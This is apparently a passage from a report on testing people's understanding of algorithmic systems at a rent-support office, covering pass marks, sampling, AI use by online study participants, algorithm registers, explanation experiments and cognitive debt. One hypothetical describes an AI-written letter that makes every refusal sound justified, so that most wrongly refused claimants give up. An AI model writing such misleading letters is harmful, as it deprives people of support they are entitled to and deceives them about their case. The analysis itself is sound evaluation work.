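The pilot also shows whether the test is too easy or too hard. In a *ceiling effect*, so many people score near the maximum that the test can't distinguish good understanding from very good understanding, or show that a new leaflet has helped. In a *floor effect*, nearly everyone scores close to zero or to what they would get by guessing. The tester can then add harder or easier questions.

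A question that everyone answers correctly is useless for comparing two groups, but it may still belong in a test that people have to pass. Even if all the caseworkers in the pilot know that people from shelters are exempt from the residence condition, the office would still want to find out if a new colleague doesn't know this.

The tester should also decide when to ask people how well they think they understand the system. Participants in the restaurant experiment rated their own understanding lower after answering the six test questions than before. If one group gives ratings before the test and another afterwards, their ratings aren't comparable.

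### Setting a pass mark

A test can involve two thresholds, one for the score a person needs to pass, such as 16 out of 20, and one for the share of the group that has to pass, such as 80 percent. Both should depend on how much harm mistakes would cause, and the office has to set them before it sees any results. The FDA expects a target for each primary objective, and that target can be higher where a misunderstanding would be dangerous than where it would be minor.

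A total score can hide a serious gap. Suppose a caseworker correctly answers 14 of 15 questions about the rules but none of the five about the AI score. With a pass mark of 70 percent, she would pass even though she doesn't know which claims the model will send to review. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, proposes "non-compensatory" rules for tests of how well staff use AI, under which a high score in one area can't make up for failure in another. Nobody has yet tested whether such rules lead to better decisions about staff than a simple total does.

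The group's result needs an interval, because another sample of people would have given a slightly different one. If 34 of 40 officials pass, the rate is 85 percent. The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that are compatible with such a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.85), n is the number of people (40), and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The result is 0.82 ± 0.11, or about 71 to 93 percent. If the requirement is that 80 percent of officials understand the system, this test has not shown that it is met, because the true rate could well be 75 percent. The FDA applies the same logic to studies of drug labels, which succeed only if the lower end of the 95 percent interval is above the target.

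With 40 officials, 37 would have to pass for the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 80 percent. If 85 percent of those tested passed, the office would need to have tested about 250. But if the true pass rate were 85 percent, about half of studies that size would fail by chance. The FDA recommends a sample large enough to keep this risk between 10 and 20 percent. To keep it at 20 percent, the office would need about 470 people if the true rate is 85 percent, or about 110 if it is 90 percent.

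These calculations apply when the people tested represent a larger group. If the office employs only 40 officials and tests them all, the 85 percent pass rate covers its whole staff and has no sampling error. The interval matters again if the office wants to draw conclusions about the officials it will hire next year.

### Choosing the people

The FDA recommends that companies draw the sample from everyone who might use the medicine, with very few exclusions, and include enough people with low literacy to give a separate result for them. Their share of the sample should match their share of the US adult population, and they should be spread evenly over reading levels from fourth to eighth grade. The FDA advises measuring literacy with a short reading test, such as the Rapid Estimate of Adult Literacy in Medicine, because years of schooling are not a reliable substitute.

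The rent-support office would miss many of these people if it recruited through its website. It could recruit in waiting rooms, shelters and advice charities instead. It would also need some tenants who have never applied, since they may include those who understand the rules least. When a drug study tests whether people can tell if a medicine is suitable for them, the FDA recommends including extra people for whom the medicine would be dangerous. The office could similarly include extra people who are most likely to be hurt by a misunderstanding, such as those who have just left a shelter.

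Someone who reads poorly may understand the leaflet but not the test. An interviewer who asks the questions aloud can prevent this, but may also lead people towards the right answer, so the FDA recommends training interviewers and giving them a script. A question's wording can also suggest the answer, as in "Maria missed the deadline and called the office. Was that right?" Asking "Maria missed the deadline. What should she do?" avoids this.

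The office then has to report the groups separately. Suppose it tests 200 claimants, and 170 of 180 ordinary readers pass but only 10 of 20 weak readers do. The overall pass rate is 90 percent, with an interval of about 85 to 93 percent, all of it above a target of 80 percent. Among weak readers the pass rate is 50 percent. With only 20 of them, the interval runs from 30 to 70 percent, so the leaflet misses the target for these readers even at the upper end.

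### Testing with and without help

People in a label study can look at the label while they answer, because they would have it at home. The FDA is therefore measuring an aided score, as defined earlier. An aided score suits any task for which people normally have the document and the time to read it. For example, a test should give the leaflet to a claimant who would fill in the form at home, and the source code to a programmer tracing a wrong payment.

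An unaided score is more useful when people have to act before they can look anything up, or have to notice something nobody has told them to check. For example, a caseworker needs to realise at once that the person at her counter may be exempt. The rule book would confirm the exemption, but she will only open the book if she already suspects one. Unaided scores also show what staff could still do if the AI system failed or the vendor went bankrupt.

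The test should have separate conditions for documents and AI assistance, because a rule book leaves the caseworker to apply the rules, while a chatbot may do the whole task. Suppose caseworkers average 60 percent unaided, 80 percent with the rule book, and 90 percent with the rule book and a chatbot. To interpret the last figure, the office should also give the test to the chatbot alone. If it also scores 90 percent, the caseworkers' 90 percent is no evidence that they understand anything. A better test would then include claims the chatbot gets wrong and count how often the caseworkers overrule it.

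To compare the conditions, the office needs two or three equally difficult versions of the test, since people would remember the answers from one condition to the next. Each person takes a different version in each condition, and the office varies the order so that practice doesn't favour one condition.

### Secret use of AI in online tests

An unaided score means little if people secretly had help. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a range of behaviour, from asking a chatbot about part of a task to having an AI agent complete the whole study. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy on two websites that pay people to take part in studies. They judged that fewer than 10 percent of participants on Prolific and more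 than 80 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk had used AI for at least one written answer.

Most estimates of how often online study participants use AI come from suspicious-looking answers or from what people admit. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) used more direct evidence, matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 completed studies. AI help appeared in only 1 percent of these studies, and 5 percent of the workers accounted for 64 percent of the cases. The 1 percent figure leaves out other chatbots, which most of these workers also used.

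Participants may use AI more often in a comprehension test than in the average study. AI use was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and about half of the cases involved knowledge or reasoning, such as reading comprehension. Multiple-choice questions give little protection, since about half of the cases involved ratings, choices or exact answers. Participants also risk little by using AI, since researchers paid for 99.6 percent of the AI-assisted work, including all 60 cases in which the instructions had clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record.

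The damage depends on what share of participants use a chatbot. Suppose people average 60 percent on a test and a chatbot scores 95 percent. If 1 percent of participants have a chatbot answer the whole test, the average rises by about a third of a point, which hardly matters. If 80 percent do, it rises to 88 percent, and the office would wrongly conclude that its leaflet works very well.

Xu and Malkin also tried to prevent AI use. They asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, and none appeared to do so. But fewer than five would have been expected to use it without the request, so this is weak evidence that asking works. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but lowered the quality of the answers. They recommend recording keystrokes and pasted text, which they had told participants about in the consent form. These records can't prove whether a particular participant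 used AI, because someone may leave the page to answer the door, or read a multiple-choice question to a chatbot on her phone without leaving a trace.

The office can avoid most of the problem with its own staff by testing them in person. Claimants could take the test in the waiting room or in a video interview. If an online test is the only affordable option, the office should state plainly whether AI is allowed, ask people at the end whether they used it, and promise to pay them whatever they answer. It should decide beforehand what counts as suspicious, then report the results with and without the suspicious cases. Testing a small comparison group in person would show whether the online scores are implausibly high.

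### Standard tests and comparable reports

Researchers who study whether people understand AI systems still tend to write a new test for each study, and they don't agree on what to ask. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the questions that studies used to measure understanding. Many asked people whether they agreed with statements such as "Explanations are easily understandable", which measures perceived understanding. One study asked which three factors had most influenced a cancer diagnosis, a question with a right answer. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) also found inconsistent measurement across user studies.

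Statistical validation doesn't solve this problem if the scale measures something other than comprehension. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) presents two validated scales that measure how well people feel they understand the facts that go into a model, such as a claimant's income or address history. The office could use them to find confusing questions on its form, but not to identify which claimants misunderstand those questions.

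Researchers have made more progress on testing general knowledge of AI. Verí reviews several recent tests with right and wrong answers. AICOS-S has 12 questions, and the median score among 2,131 German-speaking adults was 8. Scores on another test, GLAT, predicted how well students did on tasks with generative AI better than the students' ratings of their own ability did. Verí also combined three studies in which people rated their knowledge of AI and took a test. The correlation between ratings and scores was 0.055, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.16, though all three studies came from the same research programme.

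A caseworker who scores 11 out of 12 on AICOS-S knows more about AI than most people, but none of the questions concern the model that scores rent claims. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) examined whether such scores predict performance on real tasks. According to Verí, the study took place in a US Navy robotics training programme, where a scenario resembling the job was a better measure of applied skill than the general tests. Verí found no validated pass marks for the workplace, and no validated test that covers every task involved in supervising an AI agent, such as limiting its permissions and checking its reports that a task is finished.

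No single set of questions could suit every institution, but the procedure is easier to standardise. The FDA takes this approach with medicines, letting each company write its own questions while advising all of them to set targets in advance, test people who read poorly and record answers word for word. A benefit office could publish the same details along with its questions, the help it allowed, how many people declined to take part and the results for each type of question.

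Such a report should also say that the test measured only comprehension. The FDA warns that label studies don't predict what people will do with a medicine, and uses separate studies of actual use to find out. The rent-support office could similarly follow consenting claimants for a few months after the test to see whether those who knew they qualified went on to apply.

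## Why published information can leave people without understanding

The information that the rent-support office publishes helps a claimant only if she finds, reads, understands and uses it. Some claimants drop out at each step.

Suppose 10,000 households apply in a year, and the office puts a page online that explains why some claims go to review.

| Step | Share who get through it | Households left |
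|---|---|---|
| The office publishes the page | 100% | 10,000 |
| They find it | 20% | 2,000 |
| They read it | 50% | 1,000 |
| They understand it | 40% | 400 |
| They use it, for example to fill in a blank field | 50% | 200 |

Only 2 percent of households benefit. The shares multiply, so the office gains most by raising the share it can increase by the largest factor. Printing the link on every letter might raise the share who find the page from 20 to 80 percent, which would quadruple the number of households that benefit. Perfect wording would multiply that number by at most 2.5. The table leaves out people who get the information second-hand. One adviser at a charity who reads the page may help 200 claimants, so a low number of readers isn't always a failure.

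### Losses in public registers of algorithms

An *algorithm register* is a public database in which authorities describe the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers in 2020, and by 2024 there were 69 active ones worldwide, according to the review in Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*

Information about many algorithms is never published. Only 18 percent of countries in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) require disclosure of the algorithms that government uses, the lowest result for any indicator in the index. The Netherlands, which has done more than most countries, launched a national register in December 2022. According to NL Digital Government, a government website, the register is meant to make information about algorithms "accessible and understandable" and let citizens question the government.

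The Dutch Algorithm Register grew from 675 entries in January 2025 to 1,000 that September, according to the *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Tweede Kamer, 2025), a junior minister's letter to the lower house of parliament. In June 2026, its *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 entries and 513 affiliated organisations. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, Maastricht and Deventer had joined but published none, and Gouda had not joined.

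The Open State Foundation (2024), a campaign group, estimated in December 2024 that the register contained only 2 percent of the government algorithms that have a serious impact. The register had about 675 entries at the time, which implies a total of more than 30,000 such algorithms. It would still cover only about 4 percent of that total today. The total is an estimate, so the true share could be quite different. Even so, the *Global Index on Responsible AI* overstates the register's coverage when it describes it as an inventory of all government algorithms.

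Authorities also choose what to list. Peljto and colleagues recount criticism that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. The definition of AI can also keep systems off a register. If a register covers only "AI systems" and doesn't count rule-based programs as AI, the rent-support office would have to list its scoring model but not the program that decides who gets paid.

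Few citizens seem to find the register. The government reported just over 10,000 visitors since the opening and an average of 400 a week, in a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2022–2023 session). At that rate, at most about 21,000 different people would visit each year, in a country of almost 18 million. These are early figures, and usage may have grown with the number of entries. A survey by the consultancy KPMG, *Algoritme Vertrouwensmonitor* (2024), found that public awareness of the register was rising but still low.

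Getting more detail than a register offers can take persistence. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) used freedom-of-information requests to ask the ten largest Dutch municipalities for the impact assessments of their algorithms. Eight missed the legal deadline for a decision.

People who find a text often don't read it. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. People who have been refused rent support have more reason to read than people buying software, so a larger share of them would probably read the office's text. Gaps in the text may still put readers off. For *Rapportage Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister*, the Dutch interior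 ministry asked users of the Dutch algorithm register what they most wanted improved. They wanted fewer empty and badly completed fields, and easier browsing.

Even professional readers have trouble understanding the entries. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes how ombudsmen and civil society groups used the Dutch register to learn about a municipal system called Avola. The entry raised more questions than it answered because the information was too abstract for outsiders. The paper also warns that just stating that a risk assessment exists may give the public a false sense of security. Such statements were rare in an earlier study by Nieuwenhuizen (2024). Peljto and colleagues report that only 5 percent of the entries in that study included a fundamental rights assessment.

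A Dutch government document published by the Tweede Kamer describes a project group that helps justice and migration bodies write their entries at B1 level, the language of an intermediate learner. This should help with long sentences and rare words, but it can't supply information that an entry leaves out. A claimant could understand every word of "The system uses your details to check your claim" without learning that a blank address field raises her score.

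The last loss occurs when people understand the information but don't act on it. Someone who knows how an algorithm treated her also has to know that she can object. *Most Dutch people do not know their rights*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land, reports on a survey that 1,480 Dutch residents completed in April 2025. Only 15 percent of those invited took part, and they were probably more interested in the subject than average, so the whole population may know even less than the respondents. Authorities also need staff who can respond. The municipality that used Avola lacked the capacity to involve citizens and civil society groups in governing it.

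Registers may do more for the authorities that fill them in. Nieuwenhuizen found that registration, which she called a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", made civil servants think about whether a system was justified, its legal basis and how to manage its risks. If writing an entry led the rent-support office to ask what its model does with blank fields, claimants would benefit even if none of them read the entry. But the change would be in how well staff understand the system, so an evaluation would have to test staff to detect it.

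### The illusion of explanatory depth

People who have read about a system can also believe they understand it when they don't. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a general form of this error in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

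The fall was much smaller or absent for other kinds of knowledge, such as capital cities, recipes and film plots, so people seem to misjudge their knowledge of mechanisms in particular. One likely reason is that they can see a device's parts and know what it is for, and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. They also rarely have to explain how a device works, so they seldom discover the gap in their knowledge, whereas most people have tried to name a capital city and failed.

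A benefit office may publish a diagram with arrows from "application" to "automated check" to "decision". A claimant who has seen it knows the parts of the system and their purpose. She may feel that she understands the system until someone asks her what in her own application could send it to review.

This suggests that surveys could easily be improved by asking people to explain the system before they rate their understanding of it. That rating can still be wrong, since someone who has just struggled to write an explanation may rate their understanding too low. Answering test questions can also lower ratings, as it did in the restaurant experiment.

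### FairAware: choosing the right answer without understanding it

FairAware is a dashboard designed to let people without technical training check whether an algorithm treats groups fairly. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* tested whether its users understood what it showed them about an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built in biases by age, gender and language, so they knew where the unfairness was.

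The dashboard shows four measures for each group of candidates:

- *Group balance* compares how often the group gets a suggestion with the average for everyone.
- *Impact ratio* divides the group's rate by the rate of the best-treated group. If 10 percent of men and 7.5 percent of women get a suggestion, the ratio for women is 0.75.
- *Consistency* shows how often similar candidates get the same result.
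- *What-if fairness* shows how often a result would change if only a sensitive fact about the candidate, such as gender, were different.

The dashboard converts these to a common scale and combines them in one fairness score. Users decide how much weight each measure gets.

The 70 participants were 35 human-resources staff and 35 job seekers, recruited online. After a tutorial of about nine minutes, they took a nine-item test. They then used the dashboard for about 17 minutes and took the same test again. Questions about facts made up 16 percent of the marks, predictions 36 percent and explanations in participants' own words 48 percent. One question asked what an impact ratio of 0.75 means, and another asked people to explain how the dashboard calculates the fairness score.

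Participants' median score rose from 39.6 percent before they used the dashboard to 43.2 percent afterwards, a difference of less than half a point on a 12.5-point test. The improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.041), but no comparison group took the test twice without using the dashboard. Some or all of the gain may have come from seeing the same questions again. Participants also took the first test after the tutorial, so the study doesn't show how much the tutorial taught them.

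People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their test scores, with a correlation of 0.26. With 70 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost none (about 0.03) to moderate (about 0.47), calculated from the sample size. The ratings followed familiarity with fairness metrics much more closely (0.51), and people who found the work mentally demanding rated themselves lower (−0.43). The paper concludes that familiarity improved perceived but not measured understanding. That is slightly too strong, because familiarity with graphs also had a correlation of 0.26 with test scores.

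People's opinions of the dashboard's causal graph, a diagram of how facts about candidates relate, did not always match their ability to interpret it. Seven people named it as the most helpful part. Two of those seven could not interpret it correctly in the test, and only two had used it for the task it was built for. Five others called it hard to interpret but then interpreted it correctly.

The main practical task was to choose a characteristic, such as gender, and name the group that the algorithm treated worst. Of the 70 participants, 42 got this right. Neither their test scores nor their ratings of their own understanding predicted who would succeed. People who spent longer on the task did better, and successful participants were younger on average.

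The researchers attribute this to the dashboard, which displays the worst-scoring groups so prominently that people can find them without understanding the measures. Another 14 participants gave unclear answers, typically "gender" when the answer should have been "women". Some of them may have seen the bias but answered carelessly, which would also help explain why time made a difference and understanding apparently didn't. A sample of 70 is also too small to rule out a modest link between understanding and success.

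A dashboard that identifies the worst-treated group is useful even to someone who can't explain it, but that person may still choose the wrong response. The director of the rent-support office, for example, would know where to look if she could see that people leaving shelters have the lowest fairness score. But if she believed that a high impact ratio was a bad sign, she might approve a change that made their treatment worse.

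The study had other limits. It lasted one session and used synthetic data, and participants' answers had no consequences. Real data might be harder to judge, but people might also make more effort if something depended on their answers. The two groups of participants did not differ significantly in understanding, so working in human resources gave no clear advantage. The test was new, so its percentages can't be compared with scores from other tests.

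FairAware also recorded clicks, page visits and how often people hovered over an explanation, and none of these predicted test scores. A person may open an explanation five times because she is interested or because she is lost. A benefit office that judged its online explanations by page views would have the same problem.

### When showing how a model works doesn't help

An obvious remedy is to show people the model itself. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with about 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied facts about each apartment by fixed amounts and added up the results, so that every bathroom added $350,000.

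Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two facts or eight. All versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. Seeing the workings of the eight-fact model didn't help, and in a later analysis of the first two experiments, the people who saw them were the worst at guessing the model's predictions. Showing people how a model works can help them understand it well enough to predict its output, but perhaps only if the model is simple.

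The researchers then tested whether people would notice a mistake. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price for it was far too high because the model didn't account for how unusual this combination is. People who could see the model's workings corrected the price less than people who couldn't. In the second experiment, the researchers scaled all the prices down to typical US levels and got the same result.

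Too much information seems to have been the cause. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings almost disappeared. In the third, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw its workings corrected mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. The office could easily try both changes by marking claims that differ from the model's training data and having caseworkers write down their own judgement before they see the score.

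The evidence on whether people notice mistakes comes from only two unusual apartments, and the participants were members of the public with little at stake. An estate agent might have noticed the extra bathrooms at once. The result is still a good reason to test error detection separately from prediction.

Written explanations have also had mixed results. Waterschoot and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive restaurant recommendations with no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or the sentence and a chart. A typical explanation was that the restaurant had the highest total rating. Neither kind of explanation significantly raised measured or perceived understanding.

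| Explanation | Predict the result | Say what would change it | Judge whether it is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 52% | 82% | 69% |
| Text | 81% | 54% | 91% | 75% |
| Text and chart | 74% | 53% | 84% | 70% |

The six-point gain from text alone would be useful if real, but with about 90 people in each group, the experiment couldn't distinguish it from chance. Everyone had also practised on six examples with the friends' ratings in view, so people without an explanation could work out the rule. A claimant who gets one refusal letter has no such examples to learn from, and might gain more from an explanation.

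The rule for combining the friends' ratings did affect understanding. People understood it better when it chose the restaurant whose lowest rating was highest than when it counted ratings above a threshold. Replacing a rule may therefore improve understanding more than explaining it does, which fits the earlier finding that people can predict some algorithms without explanation.

Researchers seldom check whether people understand the explanation methods they develop. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 of these, or 0.7 percent of the total, reported a study with people. The search may have missed studies described in other words, and some of the papers are probably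 theoretical and wouldn't need a user study. But even if the true number of papers with such studies were ten times higher, more than nine in ten would still not include one.

### Learning the steps or learning what to do

Explanations can work if they teach the right thing. The clearest evidence comes from research on *deferred acceptance*, a procedure that many cities use to assign children to schools. Each student first applies to her first choice. Every school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to the next school on their lists, and a school can drop a student it was keeping for a new applicant with higher priority. When there are no more rejections, the places become final.

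Suppose three students compete for three schools with one place each.

| Student | Ranking | | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North, South, East | | North | Cleo, Ben, Ana |
| Ben | North, East, South | | South | Ana, Cleo, Ben |
| Cleo | South, North, East | | East | Ana, Ben, Cleo |

Ana and Ben apply to North, which keeps Ben. Ana then applies to South and displaces Cleo. Cleo applies to North and displaces Ben, who goes to East. Ana ends up at South, her second choice.

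If Ana had thought South was too popular and ranked East first to be safe, she would have got East, which she likes less. No ranking would have got her into North, because Ben applies there first and has higher priority. The procedure is *strategyproof*, meaning that a student can never get a better school by misreporting her preferences. Ranking the schools honestly is therefore her best strategy, but this guarantee only helps her if she knows about it.

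Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, tested how to teach people this. Their 542 participants, who were Cornell students and members of the US public, each competed with three simulated participants for prizes worth different amounts of money. The researchers randomly gave people one of five descriptions, followed by training exercises. Everyone then played ten rounds for money and answered 18 questions about whether a different ranking could have got them a better prize.

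Two of the descriptions used the idea of a *menu*, the set of prizes a person can get given the other participants' rankings and everyone's priorities. She receives the prize on her menu that she ranked highest. In the school example, Ana's menu is South and East. Her own ranking can't change the menu, so she has no reason to misreport her preferences.

| What the description taught | Score on the 18 questions | Rounds with an honest ranking |
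|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 54% | 48% |
| The usual steps | 56% | 56% |
| The steps for working out the menu | 58% | 50% |
| A textbook definition of strategyproofness | 62% | 53% |
| The idea of the menu, without the steps | 71% | 59% |

Most people could learn the steps. After training on the usual description, 76 percent correctly worked out an entire allocation by themselves on the first attempt. However, they scored only two points higher on the questions about honest ranking than people who had learned almost nothing. The sample questions in the paper have two possible answers, so both groups may have done little better than guessing.

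The short menu description worked best, although it left out how to calculate the menu. Part of the improvement probably came from practice, because people in this group trained on questions similar to those in the test. But the group with the textbook definition did nearly the same exercises and scored nine points lower, which is good evidence that the menu description itself helped.

People's behaviour changed less clearly. The gap between 48 and 59 percent honest rankings is larger than chance would usually produce (its standard error is about four points), but it is also the widest gap among several comparisons. People who had learned the usual steps ranked honestly almost as often as those given the short menu description, despite understanding the reason much less well. They may have come to feel that the procedure was fair, or just played more carefully.

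The averages obscure a sharp difference between low and high scorers. Participants who scored below about 75 percent on the questions ranked honestly about half the time, regardless of their exact score, while those who scored above about 80 percent mostly did so in 80 to 100 percent of rounds. A modest increase in understanding may therefore not change how someone ranks if their score stays below the threshold. The experiment did not randomly assign people to levels of understanding, so it can't show that crossing the threshold caused the change. People who are good at tests may also be better at working out how to play.

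The rent-support office's leaflet could have the same flaw as the usual description of school matching. It might explain how to average three months of income so clearly that nearly all claimants calculate it correctly. Some would still not realise that a household refused this month might qualify next month, when its best-paid month drops out of the average. Replacing the calculation with "If we refuse you because of your income, check again next month" would probably help more people.

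Other experiments have also found benefits. Waterschoot and colleagues cite work by Wang and Yin in which measured understanding rose when people saw which facts mattered most to a model, or which changes would alter its result. They also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that people became better at predicting a model when they could see its workings, and that interactive explanations helped. Together with the apartment experiments, these results suggest that an explanation is most likely to work when it answers the question a person faces.

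### Explanations written by AI

A language model could write each claimant an explanation in her own language, based on her own figures. No office could afford to have staff do this for thousands of claims. A claimant could learn from her letter that $2,700 in May pushed her average above the income limit, which the leaflet can explain only in general terms.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Learning Complex Legal Concepts through Storytelling*, had language models write short stories to illustrate legal doctrines. In randomised trials, people without legal training read either a definition alone or a definition and a story. The stories improved comprehension among non-native English speakers, who also retained more in a later test. This is encouraging for benefit offices, many of whose claimants read official letters in a second language. But the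 trials used only ten doctrines, and a general legal concept is easier to explain than a decision about one household, because the explanation doesn't have to match the facts of a particular case.

A letter about a decision can be clear and still be wrong. Suppose a language model receives the rule book and the file of the woman from the shelter, and has to explain why her claim is delayed. It might write that the office needs to confirm she has lived in the city for six months. This is clear and plausible, but she is exempt from that condition, and the real reason is that the scoring model reacted to a blank field. She could answer every question about the letter correctly and still come away with a false belief about her case. The office would have to check a sample of letters against what happened to the claims before testing whether people understand the letters.

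It would also have to test letters about both correct and mistaken decisions. Suppose the office sends its current letter to one group of refused claimants and an AI-written letter to another. Each group includes 100 people whom the office refused correctly and 100 whom it refused by mistake.

| Letter | Correct refusals contested | Mistaken refusals contested | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current letter | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 80 |
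| AI letter that makes every refusal sound justified | 10 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 25 |
| AI letter that helps people check the decision | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 80 |

An office that judged the letters only by the number of appeals would prefer the second, since it cuts appeals by more than two thirds. The office might conclude that claimants now understand its decisions better. But 85 of the 100 people it wrongly refused would go without support they were entitled to, compared with 60 under the current letter. The third letter doesn't reduce the number of appeals, but most of the appeals it produces are justified.

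## What happens to staff understanding when AI does the work

Staff at the rent-support office depend less on published explanations than claimants do, because they learn how the office works by working in it. A new caseworker who calculates average incomes herself will soon meet a seasonal worker whose one good month disqualifies him, and a woman from a shelter who is exempt from the residence condition. She has to look up the rules to finish these claims, and she remembers some of what she finds. If an AI system drafts every decision and she only approves it, she still sees the same claims but no longer needs to look anything up.

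Psychologists use the term *cognitive offloading* for using something outside one's head, such as a calendar, to make a task less demanding. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) describes three earlier experiments, each with 172 people, in which offloading improved performance on a task but lowered scores on a surprise memory test afterwards. The loss almost vanished when people knew about the memory test beforehand, even though they still had to offload. Apparently, people can learn while a tool does the work if they have a reason to.

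Most of the evidence on AI and staff understanding is about programmers. They were early users of AI at work, and their understanding of a program is fairly easy to check because many questions about code have right and wrong answers. These findings may not hold for caseworkers.

### Cognitive debt

Since 1992, software engineers have used the term *technical debt* for the later work created by releasing code before it is in good shape. Margaret-Anne Storey, in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), adds two other kinds of debt. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its system, and intent debt is the loss of the recorded goals and reasons behind the system. At the rent-support office, technical debt might be a tangled payment program. The office would have cognitive debt if nobody remembered that the form passes blank fields to the AI model,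 and intent debt if nobody had written down why the office averages three months of income.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review that Storey co-wrote, defines *cognitive debt* for individuals as well as teams. It is the gap between how well they understand a system and how well they need to understand it to do their work on it. A gap in one person's knowledge may do no harm if a colleague can fill it and everyone knows whom to ask, but it becomes a problem when nobody can fill it.

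Under this definition, cognitive debt can change without anyone learning or forgetting anything. Suppose the office's programmer needs to be able to answer 18 of 20 questions about the payment program to do her job, but can answer only 13. Her debt is five questions. If the city hands all repairs to the vendor and her remaining duties require only the 13 answers she already knows, her debt falls to zero, though she understands no more than before. An office that reports a fall in cognitive debt should say whether its staff learned more or had less to do.

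### Searching for errors in one's own code

Oertel and colleagues tested whether developers understand code less well when a language model helped them produce it. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each received three small Java programming tasks: removing the line break at the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. They wrote one program by hand, produced another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition and did not tell participants that a comprehension test would follow.

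They then planted errors in the code, for example by changing a plus to a minus. They put four errors in each of the two programs a participant had written and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the errors by reading the code.

| | Written by hand | Produced with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average length of the search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
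| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

Participants were 20 percent faster with code they had written by hand and found 11 percent more errors in it, a relative increase that amounts to about a third of an error per person, with four errors per program. The researchers did not test these differences in plain averages separately for significance. They tested the time per error found, which combines speed and errors found, using a statistical model that adjusted for the task, the order and each person's experience. People needed 21.7 percent less time per error in handwritten code than in chatbot code (p = 0.043). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 38 percent, so the true difference could be negligible.

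The advantage of chatbot code over unseen code is much clearer, at 52.3 percent less time per error (p < 0.001). Writing prompts and fitting the answers into a program evidently teaches people something about it. (One sentence in the paper says that people took 268 percent longer with handwritten code than with unseen code. Its own figures show the reverse, with unseen code taking about 2.7 times as long.)

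The time lost in the search was also small compared with the time saved, but this comparison leaves out the errors participants missed. They took 14 and a half minutes on average to produce a program with the chatbot and almost 25 minutes to write one by hand. They saved about ten minutes of programming and lost 30 seconds in the search, so it would take about 20 such searches to cancel out the time saved. If one of the missed errors sent wrong payments to hundreds of tenants, saving ten minutes of a programmer's time would not be worth it.

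Memory probably explains part of the difference. Participants said they found 59 percent of the errors in handwritten code, and 34 percent of those in chatbot code, because they remembered the original. They searched for errors in the same session as they programmed, so the experiment doesn't show whether handwritten code would still have an advantage a year later, when its author has forgotten the details.

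All the programs had passed the researchers' tests before the search began, so working code did not show how well its author understood it. Participants also did not check chatbot code more carefully to make up for having written less of it. In the screen recordings, 27 participants ran the supplied tests on chatbot code and 25 ran them on handwritten code. One participant described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

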